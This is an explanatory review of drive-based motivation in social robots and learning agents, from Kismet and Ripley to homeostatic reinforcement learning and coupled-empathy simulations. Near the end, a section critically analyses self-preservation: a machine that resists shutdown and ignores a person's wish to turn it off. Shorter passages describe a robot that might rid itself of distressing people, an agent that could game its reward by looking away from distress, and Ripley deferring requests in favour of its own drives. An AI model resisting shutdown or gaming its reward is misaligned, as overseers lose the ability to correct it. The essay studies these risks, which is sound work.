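A is the strength of the pull and N is its normal maximum. D is zero in a "safe zone" right around the object and grows with distance through a surrounding "comfort zone" until it reaches its maximum. The bond quality, α, is 1 for a "normal" mother, above 1 for an over-caring one and 0 for one who gives no care. C is the robot's own comfort, and φ(C) increases as comfort falls, between a lower and an upper limit.

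Suppose the robot's unease makes φ 0.8 and its distance from its mother makes D 0.5. The pull is 0.4N with a normal mother (α = 1) and 0.8N when α is 2, so a better bond keeps the robot closer to its mother. This seems to contradict Bowlby, who thought a reliable parent gives a child the confidence to explore. The model can produce his result only if good care also raises C, which weakens the pull.

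In the experiments, the researchers set both quantities by hand. They ran a simulated robot for three minutes at each of several comfort levels, then a real one for five minutes at a time. The lower the comfort level, the closer the robot stayed to the object of its attachment, which for the real robot was a tree.

A tree could serve as the "mother" because the experiments tested the robot's pull towards its attachment object, not how a bond forms. Kismet needed something with a face, such as its toy cow, whereas this robot could be attached to whatever its programmers chose. Arkin wanted useful behaviour from robots, and suggests a fuel supply or a military base as other suitable "mothers". The pull never reverses, so the robot cannot have too much closeness.

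Arkin's work with Sony on its robot dog, AIBO, aimed instead to give owners the illusion of life. The team studied how real dogs behave and gave AIBO internal variables such as hunger and thirst. When these stayed within range, the robot's "pleasantness" was high. Arousal depended on the time of day and on unexpected events, and confidence depended on how certain its recognition was. Each of the six basic emotions had a place in this three-dimensional space, much as in Kismet's, though Kismet's third dimension was stance rather than confidence.

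Masahiro Fujita of Sony extended this so that AIBO could learn the names of things. The robot stored what an object looked like, which behaviour suited it, and how that behaviour changed the robot's internal variables. A word for food would then be linked to a fall in hunger. Arkin says that the robot then knows, "in a sense", what the word means. He reports no measurements of whether any of this made owners fonder of AIBO.

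### "Ask again later"

AIBO's hunger was simulated, since the robot ran on a battery. Hsiao and Roy (2005), in *A Habit System for an Interactive Robot*, started from a real need of their robot, Ripley, which had occasionally burned out its motors. Ripley was a robot arm at MIT with a gripper and cameras at the end, and it picked up objects from a table when people asked it to.

Ripley's software estimated how hot each motor was from the force it exerted:

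h(t) = (h(t − 1) + f(t)) × e^(−Δt/300)

Here h is heat, f is the current force and Δt is the time in seconds since the last update. A motor at rest loses about 63% of its heat in five minutes. The software converted heat into an urgency between 0 and 1, which was 0.12 at the highest comfortable temperature and 0.88 when the motor became dangerously hot. If heat became the most urgent matter, Ripley lay down on the table and switched its motors off.

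Its second drive was curiosity, which in practice meant keeping track of what was on the table and where the person was. Each of six directions had its own urgency:

C = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where t is the time since Ripley last looked there, and τ is 120 seconds for the three parts of the table and 240 for the three places where a face might be.

The third drive was to respond to speech. Its level jumped from 0 to 0.8 when somebody spoke. If that was enough to outrank the other drives, it rose to 1 until Ripley had finished carrying out the request. If not, the robot said "Ask again later" and dropped the request.

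These numbers determine when Ripley refuses a person's request. Curiosity overrides the request if Ripley hasn't looked at some part of the table for about 193 seconds, or at a possible face position for about 386 seconds. Heat overrides it once a motor's temperature is about 85% of the way from comfortable to dangerous. These thresholds exclude a small bonus for whatever Ripley is already doing, which fades over about a minute. Just after Ripley has lain down, the bonus lowers the heat threshold to 71%.

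People make demands that compete with Ripley's needs rather than satisfying any of them. Hsiao and Roy set the balance with sliders that changed the weight of each drive, and some settings made the robot "paranoid" (too much looking around), "obedient" or "lazy". The design is more honest than Kismet's in one respect, because ignoring the heat would have damaged the machine. Burnouts did become rarer. Hsiao and Roy describe how Ripley behaved but don't test how people reacted when it put off their requests.

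For Ripley, the word "heavy" helped to identify the right object, but heavy things heated the motors and tended to slip. Much like Fujita, Hsiao and Roy suggest that such effects on an agent's drives make up a word's connotation, the feeling it carries beyond its literal meaning.

### Arousal and comfort in Hiolle's robots

Antoine Hiolle and his supervisor, Lola Cañamero, put attachment and learning into the same robot. Hiolle (2015) explains in *A Developmental Approach to the Study of Affective Bonds for Human-Robot Interaction* that a baby explores when things are calm and looks for its caregiver when overwhelmed. His robots do this with two quantities, arousal and comfort. They explore when arousal is low and look for a person when it is high.

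The robot's arousal rises mainly when it has difficulty learning. It has two learning systems. One is a memory that reconstructs what the sensors are detecting, and its errors are large when the scene is unfamiliar. The other sorts what the robot perceives into categories and adjusts its connections a lot when something doesn't fit. Together, the sizes of the errors and adjustments determine a level of stimulation between 0 and 1. A new toy therefore excites the robot until it has learned the toy, without a designer having to decide which toys are exciting.

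Two running averages smooth the stimulation, with ten updates a second in the first experiments:

A_inst(t + 1) = (30 × A_inst(t) + Stim(t + 1)) / 31

A_sus(t + 1) = (10 × A_sus(t) + A_inst(t + 1)) / 11

Instantaneous arousal made the robot bark as a warning, while sustained arousal controlled the rest of its behaviour. If a calm robot suddenly meets the strongest possible stimulation, sustained arousal is only 0.11 after one second but 0.71 after five, so a brief surprise has little effect on the behaviour it controls.

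A person lowers arousal by providing comfort. A touch on the robot's contact sensors is worth 1.0 and the sight of a face 0.2. When neither is present, comfort fades:

Comf(t) = β × Comf(t − 1)

In this model, sustained arousal falls at each update by 0.2 times the current comfort. Under constant maximum stimulation, picking up or patting the robot takes its sustained arousal from 1 to 0 in less than a second. If a caregiver only watches over the robot, the sight of a face holds sustained arousal at 0.56.

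Under the rule as written, the robot's comfort can stay higher if a caregiver pats it and leaves than if she pats it and stays in view. Comfort fades gradually only when the robot detects neither touch nor a face. If the caregiver leaves, comfort therefore declines slowly from 1.0, but if she stays, it drops at once to 0.2, the value the rule assigns to a face.

Hiolle compares his model with one by Stevens and Zhang, who simulated how stress and the brain's soothing chemicals interact in infants. In their model, high arousal uses up some of the soothing effect, so a very upset baby is harder to console. Hiolle deliberately left this out, which makes his robot easier to console than their simulated infant. He took from Bowlby the idea that the caregiver is a secure base whose comfort should always work, and he wanted to study exploration without another complication.

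Unlike Kismet, the robot in Hiolle's basic model also has no drive for company. It looks for a person only when it is overexcited and needs calming, so it would not look for anyone in a familiar room with nothing new to learn.

### Responsive and unresponsive caregivers

Hiolle made two kinds of robot by varying β, which sets how fast comfort fades. With β at 0.95, comfort halves in about 1.4 seconds, and in a stimulating place the "needy" robot seeks its caregiver every 10 seconds. With β at 0.995, comfort halves in about 14 seconds, and the "independent" robot seeks its caregiver every 50 seconds.

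The equations also show how a slow caregiver affects each robot. In the calculation below, stimulation stays at its maximum, and the robot starts to seek its caregiver when sustained arousal passes 0.7 (an invented threshold). She then takes either 2 or 20 seconds to arrive and touch it. After a touch, the needy robot seeks her again in about 5 seconds and the independent one in about 41. Both intervals are somewhat shorter than those in Hiolle's own set-up.

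| Robot | Free to explore if she takes 2 seconds | Free to explore if she takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Needy | 72% of the time | 21% of the time |
| Independent | 95% of the time | 67% of the time |

Both robots can spend most of their time exploring when the caregiver is attentive, but the needy robot spends most of its time waiting when the caregiver is slow. Real stimulation would fall as the robot got used to its surroundings, so the needy robot should lose less exploration time in practice. However, calling for help leaves it less time to look at the toys, so it will get used to them more slowly.

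Hiolle placed an AIBO on a children's play mat surrounded by toys and tested how it was affected by a caregiver with high, medium or low responsiveness. At the Science Museum in London, he let members of the public look after the needy and independent versions of the robot, gave them questionnaires and analysed videos of their interactions. He then used Nao, a small humanoid robot, which explored a few objects on a table and later a more crowded and varied collection.

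Overall, he found that what the robot learns, and how well it meets its other needs, depends on how well its character fits the person's responsiveness. This is more useful to a designer than a single best setting would be, but it means that a robot tuned in the laboratory with an attentive researcher may do badly with a busy family.

His solution was to let the robot adjust β to its caregiver. By the calculation above, changing from needy to independent more than triples the robot's time for exploring if the caregiver is slow, and increases it by about a third if the caregiver is quick.

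In the final version, a robot "toddler" with diabetes, Hiolle did add a social motivation alongside several other needs. It grew over time, as Kismet's social drive had, but arousal and comfort also affected it, and how fast it grew depended on how responsive the person had recently been. The robot's experience of a particular person therefore changed the need itself, which never happened in Kismet.

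As in Kismet, comfort was still a signal from a contact sensor or a face detector, so a cushion that fell on the robot would presumably have registered as comfort.

### Companion robots and language models, 2025 and 2026

Most of these robots could hardly talk, and much of their design compensated for that limitation, which language models have removed. Lim and Yalçin describe a major shift in research on empathic machines, from systems that researchers built on a theory of emotion to models that learn from vast amounts of text how a sympathetic person would reply. The new systems are much better at finding the right words, but Lim and Yalçin complain that they often lack the control and theoretical basis of the old ones. Breazeal could trace Kismet's sad expression to a drive, a releaser and a tag, but a language model's condolences have no such origin.

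Simple needs like Ripley's also appear in ordinary products. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps its battery charge within bounds by returning to its charger, and Lim and Yalçin point out that nobody thinks the vacuum has feelings about this. In 2015, Lim and Hiroshi Okuno had tried to go further with a robot that processed its physical states, such as a hot motor, through an artificial "insula", named after a brain region that registers the condition of the body. People then taught the robot with praise, prohibition and comfort, and it learned to connect their expressions with its own good and bad states.

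Lim and Yalçin are not sure anyone should complete this project. If a robot could really suffer, its makers might be harming it. The robot would also have a reason to get rid of whatever caused its distress, which they note might include people who came to it for sympathy.

*Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion* (Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella, 2026) describes a robot that uses words to appraise events, where Kismet used tags. The robot talks through what an event means in an inner monologue before it settles on an emotional response. People can hear the monologue and follow the reasoning, which they had to infer from Kismet's facial expressions. Pipitone and colleagues compared the robot's responses with the typical emotions of adults under stress, and asked observers whether they could make sense of its behaviour.

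In an interview for Masters of Scale's *How to build robots that can live alongside us*, Breazeal describes Kismet's legacy more in terms of timing than drives. She mentions motivation only in passing, as one of the things she borrowed from animals and people. She puts more stress on the "dance of communication", in which two people constantly adjust to each other's gestures and tone. Talking to a language model still feels to her like playing chess, with one move each. Her systems combine generative AI with other methods for recognising people and remembering past meetings. As far as she knows, the companies now building humanoid robots are concentrating on physical skills and not thinking deeply about how the robots will interact with people.

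Breazeal's best-known later robot was Jibo, a small tabletop companion. She founded a company in 2012 to sell it. Its designers deliberately gave it some limits, so if someone asked about religion, for example, it said it was just a robot and that they should talk to a person. During the pandemic, her group sent Jibos to people's homes to lead exercises from positive psychology, such as naming three good things in one's life. In one version the robot acted as a coach, and in another as a companion that did the exercises too. Breazeal reports that the companion had better and more lasting results.

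The company had closed by then. The interviewer, Rana el Kaliouby, had a Jibo at home and recalls that her young son cried when he heard it would go offline. He had become attached to a robot, whereas Arkin and Hiolle had worked on robots' attachment to people.

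## Learning from needs, and linking one agent's needs to another's

Kismet's programmers decided which behaviour would relieve each drive, and Kismet could not learn others. A robot can learn what satisfies its needs if relief counts as reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that bring the most reward over time. The reward often comes from a person, but *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that people give feedback less often as training goes on and praise more than they punish. A robot that calculates reward from its own needs doesn't require human feedback, but its designer has to choose those needs well.

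### Reward as a step towards the set point

Keramati and Gutkin gave this idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They treat an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood glucose. The set points together make up another point. The drive, D, is the distance between the two:

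D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current value of a quantity, and h* is its set point. If n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Kismet had a separate drive for each need, whereas here a single number sums up all of them. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that number:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot needs energy and company, each with a set point of 100. If its energy is 70 and its company is 60, the deviations are 30 and 40, and D is √(30² + 40²) = 50.

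| Action | Energy afterwards | Company afterwards | D afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 100 | 60 | 40 | +10 |
| Talk to someone | 70 | 100 | 30 | +20 |
| Talk while using up 10 units of energy | 60 | 100 | 40 | +10 |
| Talk for far too long | 70 | 160 | 67 | −17 |
| Do nothing while both needs grow | 65 | 55 | 57 | −7 |

Too much company is a punishment here, as it was for Kismet. A large unmet need also makes everything else less rewarding. If the robot's energy had been at its set point, the same conversation would have given a reward of 40 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin point out that hunger likewise suppresses sexual behaviour. With other settings, reducing a need is more rewarding when the need is greater. For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, reducing the deviation from 30 to 20 gives a reward of 500, and reducing it from 20 to 10 gives 300.

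Under this formula, an agent doesn't gain reward just by making itself lonely and then being consoled. Suppose one robot goes straight from D = 50 to D = 30, while another first lets D rise to 70 and then brings it down to 30. The first earns 20, and the second earns −20 and then +40, which is also 20 if all rewards count equally. But if a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay, the second robot's total is only 16. Keramati and Gutkin prove that as long as an agent discounts future rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points over time (with later deviations discounted too).

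Unlike a thermostat, such an agent can act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, animals were given a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response.

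They also address the experiments in which nutrients pumped into the stomach failed to reward rats. They suggest that the brain calculates the reward from what food or water is *expected* to do, judging by its taste and smell. Water through a stomach tube quenches thirst but has no taste, so the animal learns nothing from it. Saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect energy that it doesn't contain. This reconciles the theory with the experiments, but it brings back the problem of Kismet's toy cow, because an agent that estimates the value of company from appearances will learn to seek whatever looks like company.

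### Maggie learns to dance

Maggie, a social robot at the Carlos III University of Madrid, learned from its needs in a real laboratory. Castro-González, Malfaz and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Behaviors by an Autonomous Social Robot with Motivations*, gave it four drives, each of which was zero when satisfied:

- energy, which depended on the battery
- boredom, which dancing reduced to zero
- loneliness, which a stroke or a compliment reduced to zero and a blow or an insult raised by ten
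- calm, a need for quiet, which switching off the music reduced to zero

The robot's "wellbeing" fell as its drives rose, and its reward was the change in wellbeing. Bruce Blumberg's earlier system learned from each drive separately. Castro-González and colleagues point out that such a system can learn to relieve one need in a way that worsens another, a problem that a single measure of wellbeing avoids.

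Maggie could dance only when music was playing, and it could switch the music on only when it was near the player. It therefore had to learn a chain of three actions, only the last of which relieved a need. To keep the number of situations manageable, it learned about the player, the music, the charger and people separately. By my count of the listed states, this left 45 situations to learn about instead of 120. But learning about them separately also hid the connection between the player and the dance.

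The solution was to give an action credit for improving the robot's prospects with other objects. Suppose the best action Maggie can take with the music is worth 2 when the room is silent and 10 when a song is playing. Switching on the player then earns a credit of 8, before discounting, though it relieves no need. With this method, a bored Maggie learned to value dancing most and switching on the music second, and also gave a positive value to approaching the player. With standard reinforcement learning, Maggie learned only the value of dancing.

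Learning in the real world was slow, so the researchers tripled any positive reward for relieving the most urgent need. In a 700-step session without this change, Maggie still gave approaching the player a negative value. They also occasionally set a neglected drive to its maximum so that the robot got practice with needs that rarely became urgent.

Castro-González and colleagues didn't program the sequence that led to the dance, but they did decide that dancing would relieve boredom. Their rules didn't always match the needs they named. Taken literally, the rules meant that the act of switching off the music, rather than silence, relieved the need for calm, so a robot in a silent room would have had to turn the music on first.

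Maggie recognized individual people and learned about each separately, so it could come to value the company of someone who stroked it over that of someone who hit it. Kismet's social drive had ignored such differences. Maggie's loneliness depended on how people treated the robot, but it still didn't depend on those people's own well-being.

### Reachy learns to ask for a drink

Breazeal had wanted Kismet to learn which of its sounds would bring a toy. Reachy, a humanoid robot with antennae, learned something similar, though only as a simulation on a laptop. Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, gave it needs called hunger, thirst and curiosity, which a cookie, a drink and a teddy bear satisfied. Each round went as follows:

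1. The most urgent need became the robot's current motivation.
2. The robot uttered a babble, such as "wada".
3. The person, who didn't know which need it was, gave the robot one of the three objects.
4. The right object brought a reward of +1, and the robot made a cheerful sound and a gesture. The wrong one brought −1, and the robot lowered its antennae and made a sad sound.

The babbles had no meaning at the start, so the robot and the person had to settle on meanings together. In the pilot study, six adults played 13 to 16 rounds each, and the robot never reliably got what it needed in any group.

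A later, larger study of 28 people, *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people learn faster when the robot has a different happy gesture for each need than when it picks one at random. The study also varied whether the robot always used its best babble or tried a random one 10% of the time. Everyone played 25 rounds in each of the four conditions. The table converts the average rewards into the share of correct objects, which would be 33% by guessing.

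| Gestures | Robot's babbles | Rounds 2–9 | Rounds 10–17 | Rounds 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each need | Always the best | 45% | 59% | 74% |
| One for each need | Sometimes random | 40% | 59% | 65% |
| Random | Always the best | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| Random | Sometimes random | 48% | 58% | 63% |

The distinct gestures made a significant difference in the last eight rounds, but the random babbles did not. Some people found "bada" and "paba" too similar. In interviews, eleven people called the task confusing, eight found it frustrating, and one felt guilty towards Reachy for doing badly.

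This comes close to the "simple act of meaning" that Breazeal had planned for Kismet, but it is unclear how much the robot contributed to the improvement. If Reachy had stuck to one babble for each need, the person alone could have learned what each babble meant, and the reward would still have risen.

Reachy's reward was also cruder than Keramati and Gutkin's, since a drink was worth +1 however thirsty the robot was. Reachy had no need for company, and the person only supplied the things it needed. Even its "curiosity" was a need for a teddy bear. By contrast, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, use curiosity as an example of a reward that depends on what an agent has already experienced and requires no particular object.

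### Robots that can tell what a partner needs

In *Built to Learn*, Berto, Gudwin and Colombini summarize a doctoral project, completed in 2025, that started from Hull's drive-reduction theory. An early part of the project, *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), responded to the objection that reward is more than relief by adding pleasure, or "liking", to the "wanting" that comes from needs. In the simulations, agents moved around a grid with four charging stations. Agents with a medium metabolism often chose the more pleasant stations, while those with a fast metabolism put survival first because even the best station couldn't fully meet their needs.

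The project then studied how people interacted with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Thirty-six participants sat across a table of toys from the robot and played with two versions of it. Both versions had the same needs, but one prioritized play and the other affection. Nobody told the participants about the difference. They touched the robot often in both versions, even while it was recharging. They touched the affectionate version more, probably because it seemed needier, so it had less need to ask for attention.

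In the last part, two robots called Pepper and NAO faced each other across the table for ten minutes at a time. One or both had a simple theory of mind, which here means a way to infer the partner's needs. Berto and colleagues could set such a robot to put its own needs first or to help its partner unless its own needs became critical. The robots also had either the same profile (both playful or both social) or different ones. These are seven of the 18 experiments:

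| Robots set to help | Profiles | First robot's actions for its partner | Second robot's actions for its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both social | 0% | 0% |
| First only | Both playful | 40% | 0% |
| First only | Both social | 34% | 0% |
| First only | Social and playful | 5% | 0% |
| First only | Playful and social | 0% | 0% |
| Both | Both playful | 74% | 96% |
| Both | Playful and social | 0% | 0% |

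In the top row, the first robot correctly inferred its partner's need for affection every time but never acted on it. Berto and colleagues conclude that theory of mind alone doesn't produce cooperation. The setting for helping wasn't enough either, because robots with different profiles were usually too busy with their own urgent needs to help. In these experiments, a programmer wrote the willingness to help as a rule. Yoshida and Man tried putting it into the reward instead.

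### Two monkeys and one supply of food

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) turns this observation into three simulated tasks for agents with homeostatic needs.

In the simplest task, a Possessor has food and a Partner can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it eats. The Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner at each step. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

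Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

- one that knew only its own energy
- one that could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy
- one that couldn't observe the Partner, but whose own drive rose with the Partner's (affective empathy)
- one with both abilities (full empathy)

For the last two kinds, the drive was

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

An agent's own drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so regaining high energy is worth 2.94. From these values one can calculate what each action is worth to the Possessor on average, counting only the next step:

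| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Eat, without coupling | Pass, without coupling | Eat, with coupling | Pass, with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| High | Low | 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 1.18 |
| High | High | 0 | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |

Without coupling, eating is always better for the Possessor than passing, because passing gains it nothing and risks a drop in its energy. Observing the Partner doesn't change these payoffs. With coupling, passing becomes the better choice when the Possessor has enough energy and the Partner doesn't.

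A selfish Possessor has no incentive to feed its Partner, even though the run ends for both if the Partner starves. A Possessor that always eats stays at high energy and earns no further reward, because it has no need left to relieve, so ending the run early doesn't reduce its total reward.

The trained agents behaved as predicted in the table. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even when they could observe the Partner's energy, and their runs stayed short. Both kinds of Possessor with coupling kept the pair alive much longer. Those that couldn't observe the Partner passed food very often, in case it was needed. Those with full empathy passed it more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

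In the second task, the Possessor had to fetch food at one end of a row of five positions and either eat it or carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the third, both agents moved freely in a two-dimensional field. An agent couldn't move if its energy fell below −0.7 (the set point was 0), and accidents occasionally put a healthy agent in this state. Its partner then had to bring it food, or it would die when its energy reached −1. Again, agents helped only when their drives were coupled. In one run, an agent collected a pellet and took it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

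The uncoupled agents in the field didn't learn to help each other, even though each might need rescuing later. They had little incentive to help, because an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. They also discounted future reward by 1% a step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004% of an immediate one. The experiment shows that short-sighted agents don't learn to help each other out of self-interest, but it leaves open whether more far-sighted ones would.

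### Reading the partner's expression

In these experiments the Possessor received its Partner's exact energy level as an input. Real animals have to infer this from faces and behaviour, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network calculated from its energy. The Possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applied this decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.

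The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the task with the row of five positions, over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
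| Coupling, and observes the expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Coupling, and observes the decoded energy | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

In this task, a Partner that starts at its set point and never eats starves after about 333 steps. The uncoupled pairs lasted about that long, which suggests that the Possessor hardly fed its Partner. The best coupled pairs lasted about eight times as long.

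Yoshida and Man did not expect coupling to help when the decoder was untrained. They suspect the effect is related to energy being continuous in this task, since it was absent in the simpler task. An untrained decoder still produces a number that changes with the Partner's energy, so in some runs a Possessor that tried to keep this number near zero may have fed its Partner by luck. The wide confidence intervals would fit this explanation.

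### What the coupling supplied

Yoshida and Man describe their result as the emergence of prosocial behaviour. The agents learned to fetch food, carry it past the point where they could have eaten it, hand it over when it was needed and interpret an expression. But the term 0.5 × D_partner made them care from the start whether the Partner starved, much as the setting for helping did in Pepper and NAO. This doesn't make their help any less real, since some proposals for brain-like AGI assume that people also have compassion as an innate reward. However, the experiment can't explain where such a reward comes from.

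Reading the Partner also relied on the convenient assumption that both agents had exactly the same network for producing expressions. A machine couldn't learn what a human grimace means from its own expressions in this way unless its designers had made them match ours.

Another difficulty is that a coupled agent is rewarded when the *perceived* distress goes down. The simulated Possessor couldn't look away, so it could reduce that distress only by feeding its Partner. Kismet could end unpleasant stimulation by turning its head, and people sometimes cross the street to avoid a beggar. A robot with coupled drives and a movable neck might likewise learn to turn away from another's distress instead of relieving it.

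### The case for a vulnerable body

Kingson Man had argued for machines with needs before these experiments. In 2019, he and Antonio Damasio, whose somatic markers inspired Kismet's affective tags, published *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. Researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask "whose goals?" They answer that an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself, as living things do. "Today's robots lack feelings," they write, because nobody designs them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence*, 2019).

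In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the argument from feeling to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They warned that a machine which understands people's emotions without sharing them could behave like a sociopath, and proposed giving machines an artificial vulnerability. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, set out how vulnerability is supposed to lead to care:

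1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the system that makes its decisions.
2. Some damage is irreversible, and without constant effort the agent drifts towards a state in which it can no longer do anything.
3. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it has to keep many options open. They call this empowerment, meaning how much influence its actions have over what happens next.
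4. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has a reason to understand them and keep them in good condition.
5. It controls even its own body imperfectly, so there is no sharp line between itself and a reliable partner, and its concern for itself can spread to others.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it gives the agent a reason to look after others only as long as they are useful to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention care for the elderly as a job such machines might do, but a frail person who depends on a robot for everything adds very little to the robot's options.

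They cite Yoshida and Man's experiments as the most direct support for their account of care. But the agents had the same needs and could die in the same ways in all four conditions, and only those with coupling helped, so vulnerability was not enough. They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of movement to let a pet move more, although it had no explicit goal of helping. That agent was built to maximize the variety of future actions and states, and it helped when its model included the pet's states, which looks like another form of coupling.

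### Would such a machine put itself first?

A machine that tries to preserve itself might resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities.

However, agents with the same vulnerabilities can still have different priorities. Two hungry animals with one meal between them fight because they have the same need. Even the coupled Possessor eats first when both agents are hungry, because its own relief is worth 2.94 and its Partner's is worth 1.47. A designer could reverse that order by raising the weight on the Partner's relief from 0.5 to above 1. But the Partner's drive includes only energy, so the Possessor would still ignore a well-fed person's wish to turn it off.

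The argument for cooperation depends on the machine being far-sighted, but a machine that values its distant future has more to lose from being switched off, which makes the problem worse in that respect. The machine also has less reason to cooperate as it becomes able to manage without people. Whether drives with upper limits would be safer is a separate question about how much such a machine would want.

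Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect that an agent with experience of irreversible damage will avoid drastic actions in general. But an agent can't learn from damage that kills it. Keramati and Gutkin's simulations suggest one solution. An agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials, because every step away punished it and taught it to turn back. This works when danger increases gradually, but it would not help with the jar that Christov-Moore and colleagues use to illustrate irreversibility, because the jar is intact until it breaks.

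### Would a simulated need do just as well?

Neither Yoshida and Man's agents nor Reachy, in the two studies, had a body that anyone could damage. Maggie learned in the same way from its battery, which could really run down, and its boredom, which was just a number. A simulated need therefore seems to affect behaviour in the same way as a real one.

Christov-Moore and colleagues partly accept this, since they propose to test their ideas in simulations. They suggest, for example, blurring an agent's vision when its energy is low, or weakening its motors as they wear out. They care whether damage makes it harder for the agent to look after itself, not what the agent is made of. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability in the same way, but of their three tasks, only the two-dimensional field has this feature, since agents with very low energy can't move there. In the other two, a hungry Possessor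 acts just as well as a well-fed one, and coupling still led to helping.

One could go further and remove the Possessor's own need, leaving only the Partner's term in its drive. According to the formula, it would then pass food whenever the Partner was hungry and would have no reason to eat first. If trained agents did this, it would show that an agent can help without having a need of its own.

Feeling is harder to test, because we couldn't tell from a robot's better performance at sharing food whether it minds being hungry. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, define artificial emotion by its effects on an AI's internal representations and decisions, and say that it doesn't imply human-like feeling. They describe iCub robots that moved more cautiously as their batteries ran down, although nobody had programmed anything labelled anxiety. Man and Damasio, by contrast, want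 a state that the machine experiences. Lim and Yalçin compare the problem to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a system that appears to understand Chinese but doesn't.

A helpful machine might still benefit, more modestly, from having a body of its own. Yoshida and Man's Possessor learned to read its Partner from its own changing energy and expressions, so an agent whose internal state never changed would have had nothing to learn from.

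## What biology has found about the need for company, and how Kismet's drives compare

Programmers gave Kismet and Maggie a need for company, with a set point. Neuroscientists have been looking for something comparable in animals. Much of their work starts from social homeostasis, the hypothesis that animals regulate social contact around a set point, much as they regulate their intake of food or water. Matthews and Tye (2019) set out the hypothesis in *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis*, a review of how rodents' brains change after hours or days alone.

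### A set point for company

Their model has a detector that senses the amount and quality of an animal's social contact. A control centre compares this with the animal's set point. Effectors correct any difference, either by sending the animal towards or away from others or by changing its emotional state.

Detecting social contact is much harder than measuring temperature. The detector has to distinguish individuals and their rank, because an hour with a sibling is not the same as an hour with a dominant rival. Matthews and Tye expect the set point to depend on species, age, sex and past encounters, and to shift with circumstances such as hunger or the presence of predators.

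Lee, Chen and Tye (2021), in *The neural circuitry of social homeostasis*, extended the model to changes that last, and gave more attention to surplus. They combine the quality and quantity of contact into what they call social utility. In symbols, their description amounts to

U = q × f(n)

Here q is the quality of the contact and n is its quantity. The function f rises until n reaches the ideal amount and falls beyond it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f is 1 at four hours of company a day and 0.5 at either two hours or eight. Two hours with a friendly companion (q = 0.9) then give a utility of 0.45, more than the 0.2 from four hours with a hostile one (q = 0.2). Kismet's social drive had no equivalent measure of the quality of contact.

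The formula gives two hours and eight hours of the same company the same utility, so a control centre that received only U would detect a problem but could not determine whether to seek others or avoid them. Kismet's scale avoids this ambiguity because it has "lonely" at one end and "asocial" at the other.

Animals also stand to lose more from isolation than Kismet does. An isolated animal has less protection from predators and less help finding food. Matthews and Tye point out that even in the safety of a laboratory, honeybees, ants, fruit flies, mice and rats tend to live longer with company.

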